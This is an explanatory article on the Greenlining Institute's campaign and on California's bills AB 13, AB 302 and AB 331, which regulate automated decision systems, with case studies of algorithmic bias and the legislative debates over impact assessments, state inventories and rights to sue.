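# The Greenlining Institute and California's automated decision bills AB 13, AB 331 and AB 2930

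## The Greenlining Institute and its case for regulating automated decisions

Between 2021 and 2024, California's legislature considered three Assembly Bills, AB 13, AB 331 and AB 2930, that would have required those who build, sell or use automated decision systems to check them for discrimination. An automated decision system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a human decision about someone, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant or pay a benefit. The Greenlining Institute, a racial equity organization in Oakland, proposed and campaigned for AB 13. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the other two without an outside sponsor, and the Institute fully supported AB 2930 in 2024. None of the three became law in that form.

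### Redlining and greenlining

The Greenlining Institute takes its name from the opposite of redlining, which Gore-Mann and Le (2022), in *Discrimination in Technology*, define as the illegal practice of denying services to communities of color. The word "redlining" comes from 1930s maps on which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, used red to mark the neighborhoods it thought riskiest for mortgage lending, many of them Black. According to the Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), redlining accounted for 30% of the gap in homeownership and 40% of the gap in home values that Black Americans faced between 1950 and 1980. Greenlining means steering money and services toward the places that lenders avoided.

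The Greenlining Institute dates from 1993. Before it took up algorithms, it helped win SB 535, a 2012 state law that directed a quarter of the money in California's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund to communities with heavy pollution and poor economic prospects. To find these communities, the state built CalEnviroScreen, which scores about 8,000 census tracts on measures such as ozone, asthma and unemployment. CalEnviroScreen is itself a simple algorithm, and the Institute holds it up as a model. The Institute objects to how people design and use some scoring systems, not to scoring itself.

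Institute staff were writing about algorithmic bias by March 2019, when they told readers of Common Dreams (2019) to expect an official report. Vinhcent Le, the Institute's technology equity counsel, wrote that report, *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, which came out in February 2021. Gissela Moya, a fellow at the Institute, also worked on it. In an interview in the Greenlining Institute's *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions*, Le said the whole point was to build the political will to regulate AI. AB 13 was already before the legislature.

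### How a system can discriminate without data on race

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means acting from a discriminatory motive or basing a decision on a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others without justification. The Greenlining Institute gives the example of hiring software that rejects everyone under six feet tall, which excludes most women even though height is not a protected trait. Algorithmic bias is usually disparate impact, because it tends to arise from design choices made without discriminatory intent.

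One such choice concerns training data, the past cases from which a system derives its rules. Suppose a bank has for years overcharged borrowers in a mostly Black ZIP code. Software trained on the bank's records will quote a high interest rate to the next applicant who lives there, even if the records leave out race. Amazon had a similar problem when it tried in 2014 to build a tool for rating résumés from ten years of past applications, most of them probably from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. A system can also be less accurate for groups that are underrepresented in its training data. Researchers found that CheXNet, a program that reads chest X-rays, diagnosed women less accurately when only 25% of the training images came from women. The difference disappeared when the data had equal numbers of men and women.

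In the bank's case, ZIP code stands in for race. Moya pointed out in *Algorithmic racial and gender bias is real* that income can do the same, because it carries the effects of redlining and other past discrimination. The Greenlining Institute doubts that removing such variables works, since many of them also carry real information and the predictions get worse without them. It would rather have companies record how their systems treat each protected group, and it wants legal protection for companies that use race data to correct a bias.

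A badly chosen target is harder to spot. The Institute's main example comes from a study that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. A hospital system wanted to find patients who needed extra care. It had bought a large analytics package and used only one part of it, a forecast of each patient's future medical costs, to measure need.

In a hypothetical example, two patients, one White and one Black, are equally ill. The White patient sees doctors more often and had $10,000 in health care costs last year, while the Black patient had $6,000. The software forecasts about the same costs for next year, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose forecast is above $8,000. The White patient gets the extra care, but the Black patient will qualify only after becoming sick enough to cost another $2,000. White patients typically use more health care than Black patients,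 in part because they have more money and better access, so across the whole population Black patients have to be sicker to get the same help.

The software in this case forecast costs correctly, so a test that only compared forecast costs with actual costs would have missed the fault. Finding it requires comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score are. The developer made much the same point to the Institute's researchers, saying that the hospital had used the tool in a way that contradicted its design and the training that came with it. A law that binds only the developer, who makes a system, can therefore miss harm that begins with the deployer, who uses it.

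### Michigan, Arkansas and Detroit

The Institute cited three cases from other states as evidence that government needed such a law. The cases appear in its fact sheet for legislators, *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)*, and in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021).

In late 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system, MiDAS, to find fraud among people claiming benefits and, in many cases, to rule on it with no employee involved. Much of the trouble arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread each total evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week and to have hidden that income while claiming. In one batch of 14,454 cases, staff overturned 6,872 findings,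 and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives this averaging as the reason for 72% of those reversals. Penalties were as high as four times the original sum. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, recounts that people lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and that some went bankrupt.

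The fact sheet puts the number of people wrongly accused at 40,000. The state's figures suggest that this is somewhat too high. In May 2017 the agency used 40,000 for everyone whose case it was reviewing, guilty or not. The final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), was 49,910 people accused. Staff had reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in all. Some people had more than one case, so the reversals probably cover more than 30,000 people. The agency added that most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but without meaning to cheat.

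The Senate committee's staff also wrote that fewer than 8% of the fraud charges proved legitimate on appeal, a figure that comes from a state audit. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Sending a case back did not clear the accused, and few of the accused appealed. Appeals settled only 4,955 cases from the whole period. Even so, both the audit and the later review found that fraud findings made by the computer without human involvement were usually wrong.

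Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for aides who help disabled people at home. Nurses decided how many hours of help each person received until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm to set the hours for about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Around 4,000 of them faced cuts of 20 to 50%, by the plaintiffs' lawyer's count in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Some of the cuts came from the algorithm working as intended, but others were errors. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, and that this came to light only because Legal Aid of Arkansas sued.

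The committee's staff wrote that an estimated 19% of Arkansas Medicaid beneficiaries had their benefits wrongly cut. Since the formula applied only to the home-care program, the percentage makes sense only as a share of that program, or about 1,500 people. Staff also wrote that the courts had found the system impossible to challenge effectively, but the 2018 ruling that stopped it was narrower. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the judge found that the department had not given the public proper notice of the changes, and barred the formula until it did.

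In the Detroit case, city officials used the Market Value Analysis, a tool that grades neighborhoods by home prices, vacancies and foreclosures. Its developer encourages cities to invest first where the market is stronger. According to the Institute's report, officials used the results to justify cutting water and sewer service and withholding redevelopment money in the city's poorest and Blackest areas. The committee's staff cited the Institute for this account, so their analysis doesn't independently confirm it. The Institute's own source was *Geographies of Algorithmic Violence*, in which Safransky (2020) argues that such a tool could lead to a new kind of municipal redlining. Neither the fact sheet nor the committee's analysis gives a figure for the money Detroit's neighborhoods lost.

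Of the three cases, only Detroit is about race. The Greenlining Institute concedes in its report that it has no evidence that the Michigan or Arkansas systems erred more often for Black people than for White people, or for women than for men. Both systems worked badly and harmed people who had lost work or needed care. The two cases are good evidence for testing software before a government relies on it, but weak evidence of discrimination. Michigan's system, MiDAS, might well have passed a test that measured only differences between racial groups.

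### Whether existing law is enough

Two broad California civil rights statutes already apply to these decisions. The Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles everyone in the state to full and equal services from businesses, regardless of race, sex, disability or other listed traits. The Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids discrimination in jobs and housing.

The Greenlining Institute objects that people can't sue over a wrong they don't know about. Someone turned down by a landlord or employer may never learn that software was involved, let alone which facts counted against them. Even if they find out, the Institute argues, proving what the system did is difficult because a court needs the algorithm, the training data and the outcome that the designers told it to predict, all of which the company or agency holds. With that access, software could be easier to judge than a manager, who can lie about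 motives. The Institute therefore wanted the law to require an impact assessment before a system affects anyone's job or benefits. This is a written evaluation of what the system is for, how it works, whom it may harm and what its makers have done about that harm.

Business groups reply that discrimination is already illegal. *Automated Decision-Making Tools*, a February 2025 position paper from the California Chamber of Commerce, describes the two statutes as rights-based and technology-neutral, so an employer who discriminates is liable whether a recruiter or a program chose the candidate. The Chamber adds that people are biased too and that good software may reduce the problem. One study in the Institute's own report gives this some support. Berkeley researchers found that online lenders using algorithms overcharged Black and Latino mortgage borrowers, but by less than traditional lenders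 did. The Chamber would accept a narrow law on precautions, provided that individuals could not sue under it.

Both sides agree that discrimination should be illegal, but they disagree about whether existing law is enough to detect it. The Chamber's position depends on people being able to find out that a biased system has harmed them and prove it under that law. The Arkansas and Michigan cases are evidence against this. Lawsuits eventually worked, but Arkansas used its formula for more than two years before the 2018 ruling. In Michigan, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people more than eight years after the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases (Michigan Attorney General, 2024).

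The Institute has to show that an assessment would have caught these faults in time. Its case is strong in Arkansas. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the suit, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had made no projections of how large the cuts would be. Running the formula on a few hundred existing patients would have produced a projection. A form filled in by the vendor, with no outside check, would have been less certain to produce one.

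### How a bill moves through the California legislature

Every California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and argues for it in hearings. Many also have a sponsor, an outside organization that proposes the bill and organizes support. When a bill has no outside sponsor, people in the capitol call it author-sponsored.

The bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which specialize in subjects such as privacy or the courts. They hear both sides and often ask for amendments in return for their votes. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which puts expensive bills on a list called the suspense file. At a single hearing, the committee announces, without debate, which bills on the list may proceed and which it is holding. A held bill normally goes no further, and no member has had to speak against it. AB 976, an earlier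 proposal for a state commission on AI in government services, was held this way in the Senate. A bill that survives goes to a vote of the full house, repeats the process in the other house and, if it passes there too, goes to the governor to sign or veto.

In a gut-and-amend, legislators replace the contents of a bill with new text, sometimes on an unrelated subject, while keeping its number. This lets them put a new proposal into a bill that has already met its early deadlines. The inactive file lists bills that have reached the floor of a house but that their authors have set aside, often for lack of votes. An author can bring such a bill back, but it dies if it is still on the file when the two-year session ends.

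## AB 13 (2021): the Institute's own bill on systems bought by the state

AB 13 began as a bill about private companies. Assemblymember Ed Chau, a Democrat from Monterey Park, had introduced a similar bill in 2020, AB 2269, which would have required businesses to test their automated decision systems continually for bias. It died in the Assembly's privacy committee. In December 2020 Chau introduced AB 13, sponsored by the Greenlining Institute, with the same main duties. He narrowed the bill in stages until the Senate shelved it in August 2021. One part, requiring a list of the high-risk systems that state agencies use, became law in 2023 through another bill.

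### From private business to state purchasing

The California Legislature's *2021 Bill Text CA A.B. 13* (2021) includes the summary of the first version as deleted text. Under that version, a business would have had to check whether its system had a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected group, whether the system served a reasonable purpose, and whether an alternative would do less harm. Courts ask much the same questions in disparate impact cases. The business would have had to report on its assessment every year to the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, the state's financial regulator, and violations would have carried a civil penalty. Assemblymember Ed Chau's March 2021 fact sheet, *Assembly Bill (AB) 13* (2021), still describes duties on "any business in California".

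On March 25, 2021, Chau replaced all of this with a bill about state purchasing. California normally gives a contract to the cheapest bidder who can do the job, but it buys information technology on a broader test of value that includes quality and reliability. For high-risk systems, the new text would have added a bidder's efforts to prevent disparate impacts to that test.

The bill also barred agencies from considering a bid without an impact assessment from the bidder. Within 10 days of awarding the contract, the agency had to file its own accountability report, covering the data it would feed into the system, staff training, costs, and its plan for finding and reducing disparate impacts. The Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computer projects, would have posted both documents online for the length of the contract. Requiring both made sense because a vendor's assessment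 alone could easily have missed the unfairness in the hospital case, which came from how the buyer used an accurate forecast.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which Chau chaired, passed this version 9 to 0 on April 8. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, then released it on May 20 by 12 votes to 3. According to the committee's *Preliminary Suspense Results May 20 2021* (2021), the release was on condition that Chau clarify the definition of an automated decision system. The full Assembly passed the bill 52 to 16 on June 1.

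### The June 2021 version

Chau's largest concession came in the Senate. The Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 8 to 3 on June 22, with amendments that went into the text two days later. The amended bill only required agencies to "encourage" bidders to submit an impact assessment, so a vendor could skip it and still compete.

The June text defined an automated decision system as a computational process whose "simplified output" supports or replaces human decision-making and materially affects people. An output counted as simplified if it had fewer dimensions than the inputs. A credit score, for example, reduces many facts about a borrower to one number.

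A use of such a system was a "high-risk application" if it met any one of four tests:

- It posed a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or was likely to produce inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
- It affected someone's legal rights, health, well-being, or economic, property or employment interests.
- It involved information about the race, religion, health, criminal record or similar traits of a significant number of people.
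- It met further criteria that the Department of Technology might set by regulation.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected the term to cover software that decides who is eligible for public benefits, screens job applicants or predicts whether someone will commit another crime.

A bidder who submitted an assessment would have named the system and its version, described what it could do, including foreseeable uses beyond the proposed one, and explained how its inputs led to its outputs. The bidder would also have described any tests for error and bias, any potential disparate impacts, its policies for finding such impacts, and the best ways to use the system without causing them. The bill did not require an outside audit. According to committee staff, supporters saw the assessment as essentially a worksheet to make companies and agencies think hard about a system before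 using it.

By this stage, amendments had removed most of what the agency itself had to report. An agency would still have had to forward the winning bidder's assessment, if there was one, and a statement of how members of the public could see, correct or object to the system's results. The Department of Technology could publish the assessment but was no longer required to, and it had to keep trade secrets and other proprietary information confidential.

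The June text added one duty. By June 30, 2023, the department would have had to inventory every high-risk system that state agencies were using, developing, buying or proposing. Because the assessments applied only to purchases from 2023 onward, the inventory was the only part of the bill that would have covered systems already in use.

The Institute's fact sheet from that month correctly describes the bill as "encouraging" assessments. Its press release on the July vote, *Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act Passes Key Committee*, promises accountability and "criteria for the procurement" of high-risk systems but doesn't mention that bidders could decline the assessments. In the release, Vinhcent Le called the bill "key first steps".

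### The opponents' case

Business groups still opposed the bill after the assessment became voluntary. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2021), a letter to senators dated July 15, opposed the June version on behalf of 27 organizations, including the technology trade groups TechNet and the Internet Association. Trade associations for grocers, truckers and title insurers also signed. Few of their members sell decision software to the state, so these associations were probably more worried that a later law covering their members would use the same definition.

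The Chamber argued that a voluntary assessment would become compulsory in practice, because a bid without one would be at a disadvantage, and that this would discourage companies from bidding. The Senate committee's staff, who had seen the same argument before their July 13 hearing, replied that making the assessment mandatory for everyone would also remove the disadvantage. That answers the complaint about unfairness, but not the concern that some companies wouldn't bid. The same coalition had opposed the mandatory version in the spring, saying that it would slow purchases, raise the price of bids and shut out small firms. In its April analysis, *AB 13 (Chau)*, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2021) conceded that buying might take longer and cost more, but thought this reasonable because a bad system could harm many people and get the state sued.

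The Chamber also objected that a company filling in the assessment would "essentially admit to potential violations" of the Unruh Civil Rights Act, in a document that might become public. Staff answered that the opponents seemed to prefer leaving such harms unexamined. They wrote that a bidder who found a disparate impact could fix the system before bidding, and that if nobody could fix it, rival bidders would have the same problem. The point about fixing the system first is persuasive. But competing products need not share the same flaws, and a company that tested its software honestly could look worse than a rival that had never tested. Trade secret protection might not have helped, because a finding that software rejects more Black applicants isn't obviously a trade secret.

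The coalition had made a separate argument about trade secrets in April, when the bill still required publication. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that the bill did not require anyone to publish trade secrets. They added that the state should not use a system to make consequential decisions if the vendor could not explain it well enough to complete the assessment.

The definition drew the most persistent criticism. In the spring the coalition had claimed that it covered every calculator, because adding 1 and 2 turns two inputs into one output. Assembly staff replied that joining two lengths of string produces another length, so the number of dimensions stays the same. The coalition's argument was stronger, because in mathematics a function that turns two numbers into one does reduce the dimension. The June text exempted calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters by name,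 but as examples of tools that do not "automate, support, or replace" human decision-making. The Chamber complained that this only repeated the definition with the word "not" added. The complaint was reasonable, because a spreadsheet that ranks people for a benefit supports a decision, and the text does not make clear whether it is exempt. Supporters expected the Department of Technology to settle such cases in its guidelines.

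Finally, the Chamber wanted the Legislature to wait for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters had created in 2020, to write rules on automated decision-making. The committee's staff noted that the agency's task concerned businesses' use of the technology, and people's rights to get information about it or opt out. AB 13 by then dealt only with state agencies, so waiting would not have produced rules for the systems in the bill, though it might have produced a shared definition.

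Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, thought even the mandatory version was too weak. It wanted a ban on using artificial intelligence to profile people when deciding their access to housing, education, health care and other basic services. It also wanted vendors to tell agencies about significant changes to their algorithms, and an independent body to review the assessments and choose the vendors. Finally, it wanted the bill to cover systems that agencies build themselves. Otherwise, an agency could have avoided the assessment by writing the same formula in-house.

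### How AB 13 ended

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AB 13 on July 13 by 8 votes to 1, after Chau agreed to narrow it again. The bill now covered only systems that "substantially assist" or replace a discretionary human decision. Previously, a system had only to "support" a decision, which did not have to be discretionary. An agency whose caseworkers looked at a fraud score among other evidence could have argued that the score did not substantially assist them. The amendments dropped the test for unfair or biased decisions and reduced the four tests for a high-risk application to two: a likely high impact on someone's legal rights, health or economic interests, or a likely material risk of harm from the use of sensitive information about many people. But they also added two more inventories, in 2025 and 2027, and required the Department of Technology to write regulations, which had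 been optional.

According to LegiScan's *CA AB13*, the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on August 16, 2021, and held it there on August 26. LegiScan lists no reason, as is usual with the suspense file. CalChamber credited its own coalition for the hold and called AB 13 a "two year bill", which meant the Senate could take it up again in 2022.

In August 2022, Assemblymember Chris Holden took over the bill and replaced its contents with an appropriation for the California Victim Compensation Board, which compensates people imprisoned for crimes they did not commit. CalMatters' *AB 13* reports that the new text provided $2,497,600 for specified claims. Both houses passed it unopposed, and the governor signed it on September 2. AB 13 became Chapter 230 of 2022 and contains nothing about automated decisions.

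### AB 302 and the first inventory

In 2023, Assemblymember Chris Ward revived the inventory in AB 302, again with the Institute as sponsor. The bill dropped the impact assessments and required the Department of Technology to list all high-risk systems that state agencies were using, developing, buying or proposing. The department had to report to the Legislature by January 1, 2025, and then every year until 2029. Each entry had to describe what the system helps decide, any research on whether it works, the personal data it uses, any precautions against error and bias, and any way to contest a decision.

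The definition was broader than the one in the last version of AB 13 in one respect, since a system only had to "assist" a discretionary decision, not substantially assist it. The decision had to have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples were housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The definition also covered systems that agencies built themselves, which Consumer Reports had wanted AB 13 to cover. The University of California, the courts and the Legislature were exempt.

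The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) lists no known opponents and records a 79 to 0 vote on the Assembly floor. The bill imposed no duties on companies and did not require any agency to test or stop using a system. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2023, and that it became Chapter 800 of that year's statutes.

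For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed a form to 204 agencies, counting each California State University campus separately. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) says that 198 replied and none reported a high-risk system.

This was hard to believe, because Ward had told the Senate committee in 2023 that agencies were already using automated systems to detect fraud in unemployment claims and tax filings. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a CalMatters story, describes two systems that reporters had cited when they questioned the answer. Prison officials had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The Employment Development Department, which runs unemployment insurance, had a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. The department was one of the agencies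 that had answered the survey.

### What the second inventory found

The second report came out on June 12, 2026, according to Stocktonia (2026), more than five months after it was due. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) covers 182 agencies and lists six high-risk systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
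| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Which rehabilitation programs a prisoner needs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Priority for education programs, access to community reentry programs and level of parole supervision |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | The response to a parole violation, and whether to end someone's parole |
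| Proctorio | California State University | Whether a student may be cheating in an exam |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Whether a student's work may be AI-generated |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Whether to ask an unemployment claimant for more information |

The inventory also includes a program being developed to check cannabis packaging for designs that appeal to children, and a chatbot for screening job applicants that one university campus tried and then dropped in October 2025.

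Some entries contain the kind of detail the Institute had wanted. The Static Risk Assessment uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. People with the highest score, 5, cannot join the community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. In its entry on Turnitin, the university acknowledges outside studies in which the software wrongly flagged writing, especially by non-native English speakers.

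The entries give much less information about discrimination. The corrections department refers to validation studies, and the employment department promises a "thorough analysis" if it detects bias. But no entry gives an error rate or compares results by race or sex, so a reader can't tell whether the scores California gives parolees are less accurate for Black parolees than for White ones.

Six agencies withdrew seven other systems after first reporting them. Several of the withdrawals look reasonable. For example, two traffic research tools and a cybersecurity program do not make decisions about individuals. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling is harder to judge. The department said the system was only a compilation of data, which the law exempts. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven withdrawals.

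The department attributed the longer list to closer checking, including meetings with agencies. According to its report, however, those meetings were with agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. They could help the department remove mistaken entries, but not find systems that an agency had failed to mention. Agencies could add systems after the deadline, but each still decided for itself what counted.

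CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), a commentary by Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law, criticizes this reliance on self-reporting. When they requested the records behind the first inventory, they received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. The law has no process for verifying answers and no penalty for false ones. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems missing even from the second inventory: one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, and one that predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. The home care system closely resembles the Arkansas system that the Institute had cited as a reason for AB 13.

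The department's reading of the law may leave out other systems. It says in its report that the six areas named in the definition do not cover "tax-related" systems, for example. But the law introduces those areas with the word "including", which makes them examples. The inventory also has an entry for unemployment benefits, which are not among the six. Tax fraud detection was one of the uses Ward described when he proposed the law.

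CalMatters also noted that the inventory omits the state's generative AI projects, such as Poppy, an assistant that drafts documents for state employees. This gap is less serious because a drafting tool doesn't normally score people or recommend what should happen to them.

Copeland and Glaberson argue that perhaps the most fundamental problem is that an inventory accepts and helps entrench the use of these systems. The change from zero systems to six suggests that disclosure has some value, since the initial answer of zero gave journalists and researchers a specific claim to disprove. But the correction took about a year and a half, and the law gives the department no power to stop a system that works badly. SB 1248, which would have prohibited state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system, died in the appropriations process in May 2026.

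## AB 331 (2023): duties for private companies and a right to sue

In 2023 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, proposed AB 331, which would have put duties on almost anyone in California who made or used software for important decisions about people. It covered private companies, which Chau had dropped from AB 13. The version she introduced on January 30 only stated an intention to pass an "Artificial Intelligence Act", and she added the duties in March. Her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate Automated Decision Tools* (2023) called the bill the first of its kind in the state, although Chau had twice proposed similar duties for businesses.

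### From state contracts to landlords, employers and banks

AB 331 applied to individuals, companies, and state and local agencies. It listed 11 kinds of consequential decision: employment, education, housing, essential utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services, voting, and access to benefits or services or the assignment of penalties. Employment included automated task assignment, so committee staff thought software that schedules fast food workers' shifts would probably count.

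The bill called the software an "automated decision tool". A tool had to use artificial intelligence, which the bill defined broadly enough to include many simple formulas. It also had to be specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or be a "controlling factor" in them. The bill did not define "controlling factor", but staff took it to mean that a significantly different output would have changed the decision, as when a credit score can outweigh everything else in a loan application.

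The wording about marketing left a gap. The hospital system in the Institute's main example used a cost forecast to choose patients, although the forecast was not designed for that. If the developer had never marketed it for that purpose and the hospital system had not modified it, the hospital system could have argued that AB 331 did not apply.

Bauer-Kahan modeled the bill on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as she told members at the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2023). The Blueprint is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Under its five principles, systems should be safe and effective, algorithms should not discriminate, and people should have a say in how others use their data. People should also know when a system affects them, be able to reach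 a human, and be able to opt out where appropriate.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023) matched four of these principles to parts of AB 331. The bill's impact assessments corresponded to safety, and it also banned discrimination, required that people be notified and gave them a limited right to an alternative process. It left out data privacy, which earlier California laws covered. The Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, included in CalMatters' *AB 331* (2023), noted that the Blueprint went considerably further. For example, the Blueprint calls for consulting the public while designing a system, which AB 331 did not require.

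The privacy committee's staff called AB 331 author-sponsored, and their April 11 analysis lists four supporters: Oakland Privacy, the Santa Monica Democratic Club, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network and the NAACP's conference for California and Hawaii. The Algorithmic Justice League had joined them by the Judiciary Committee's hearing a week later. Neither committee listed the Greenlining Institute as a supporter or opponent, and it does not appear in the Appropriations Committee's analysis or CalMatters' table of positions. The bill it sponsored that year was AB 302, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

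### The duties, applied to one landlord

Suppose a landlord with 30 employees buys a tenant-screening score from a software company. The score runs from 0 to 100 and draws on credit history, income and eviction records. The landlord automatically rejects anyone below 60. The bill's last version, dated April 19, would have imposed duties on both the software company, as the developer, and the landlord, as the deployer (California Legislature, *AB-331 Automated decision tools*, 2023).

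The software company would have had to assess the score by January 1, 2025, then every year and as soon as feasible after a significant update. The assessment would have had to cover the score's purpose, its outputs, the type of data it used, and how a person could use or monitor it. The company would also have had to analyze potential adverse impacts by sex, race, age, disability and seven other traits, and describe what it had done about any risk of discrimination it knew of.

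The company would also have had to give the landlord a statement of the score's intended uses and known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination. The statement would have had to describe the type of training data and how the company had evaluated the score before selling it. The company could have withheld trade secrets.

The landlord's own assessment would have included much of the same information, plus the landlord's safeguards and any difference between how the landlord used the score and how the company intended it to be used. If the company had designed the score to predict missed rent and the landlord also used it to set security deposits, the landlord would have had to write that down. A similar comparison might have exposed the hospital's mistake. Small developers had no exemption from the assessment requirement, but landlords with fewer than 25 employees could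 have skipped their assessment unless their tool had affected more than 999 people in a year.

Both companies needed a governance program, meaning a set of safeguards against discrimination suited to their size and resources, with at least one employee in charge. If that employee reported a suspected violation in good faith, the company had to promptly investigate. Each company also had to publish a summary of the tools it used or sold and how it managed their risks.

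The bill required the landlord to tell applicants that it was using the score, either beforehand or at the time. The notice had to give the score's purpose, the landlord's contact details and a plain description of what the software and any staff did. It did not have to include the score itself or the reasons for a rejection. This would have addressed part of the Institute's complaint about existing law, because applicants would have learned that software was involved, but they would not have learned which facts had counted against them.

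Because this landlord rejects people on the score alone, an applicant could have asked for a different process, such as a manager checking pay stubs and references. The landlord would have had to agree if this was technically feasible. The right did not apply if a person had any real say in the decision. The bill set no standard for how careful that person's review had to be, so a landlord might have avoided the requirement by having a manager glance at each rejection.

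The landlord also could not use the score if that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as "unjustified differential treatment or impacts" that disfavor people in a protected group. Suppose the score counts eviction cases that tenants won, so the landlord turns away many more Black applicants who would have paid their rent. The landlord would probably have broken the ban, even without intending to discriminate. The bill did not explain when a difference is justified, so courts would have had to decide.

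The bill gave each company 60 days after completing an assessment to send it to the Civil Rights Department, the state agency that enforces the Fair Employment and Housing Act. The department could fine a company up to $10,000 for each day it used a tool without a filed assessment, so the landlord could have owed as much as $300,000 after 30 days.

The bill was less strict about what went into an assessment. In *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee* (2023), the assemblymember's office promised that assessments would cover "the rigor of the statistical analysis". The bill's text required an analysis of potential harm but no particular statistical test, error limit or outside audit, so the landlord might have met the requirement with a few paragraphs.

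### Who could sue

Opponents objected most strongly to the private right of action. The April 13 version, the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), would have let anyone sue a developer or deployer from January 1, 2026, over any breach of the bill, even a missing assessment. A successful plaintiff could have won compensatory damages, legal costs, a declaration of the parties' rights, and an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice). Anyone seeking an injunction would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the company could have blocked that claim by fixing the violation and stating in writing that no more would occur.

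Bauer-Kahan narrowed the right to sue when the Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 18. Committee staff had pointed out that individuals had no clear way to find out whether a company had filed its assessment, and that people could sue companies they had never dealt with. The new text let individuals sue only deployers, and only for discrimination that they could prove had caused them actual harm. The bill listed damages, a declaration and legal costs as remedies.

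The Attorney General and local public attorneys would have enforced the other duties. They could have sought injunctions but not damages. Under the amendments, a company had 45 days to cure a violation in response to an injunction claim, and had to state under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Curing the violation would not have ended a rejected applicant's suit against the landlord for damages. The amendments also removed a clause that would have stopped cities and counties from adopting their own rules on assessments.

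The bill would have put most of the legal risk on the buyer. If hundreds of landlords used the same biased score, applicants could have sued each landlord under the bill, but not the company that made the score.

The Judiciary Committee's staff defended the remaining right to sue with an example. Juan Soto and John Smith submit nearly identical résumés through an online portal, and its software screens out Soto. Staff acknowledged that existing civil rights law arguably covers this, but thought AB 331 would stop the employer from blaming the software. A real applicant would rarely have a rival's résumé to compare, so Soto's case would be harder than the example suggests. Staff also intended the requirement of actual harm to keep out people who use a tool only to show that it discriminates, though such testing may be one of the easier ways to detect discrimination.

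At the privacy committee's hearing, Assemblymember Bill Essayli said more bluntly that existing law already let people sue Amazon over its résumé tool. Bauer-Kahan replied, as the Institute had, that victims have to know about the discrimination, and added that her bill would make companies look for it first. Her answer is a better argument for the assessments than for a new right to sue.

### The objections of 19 trade associations

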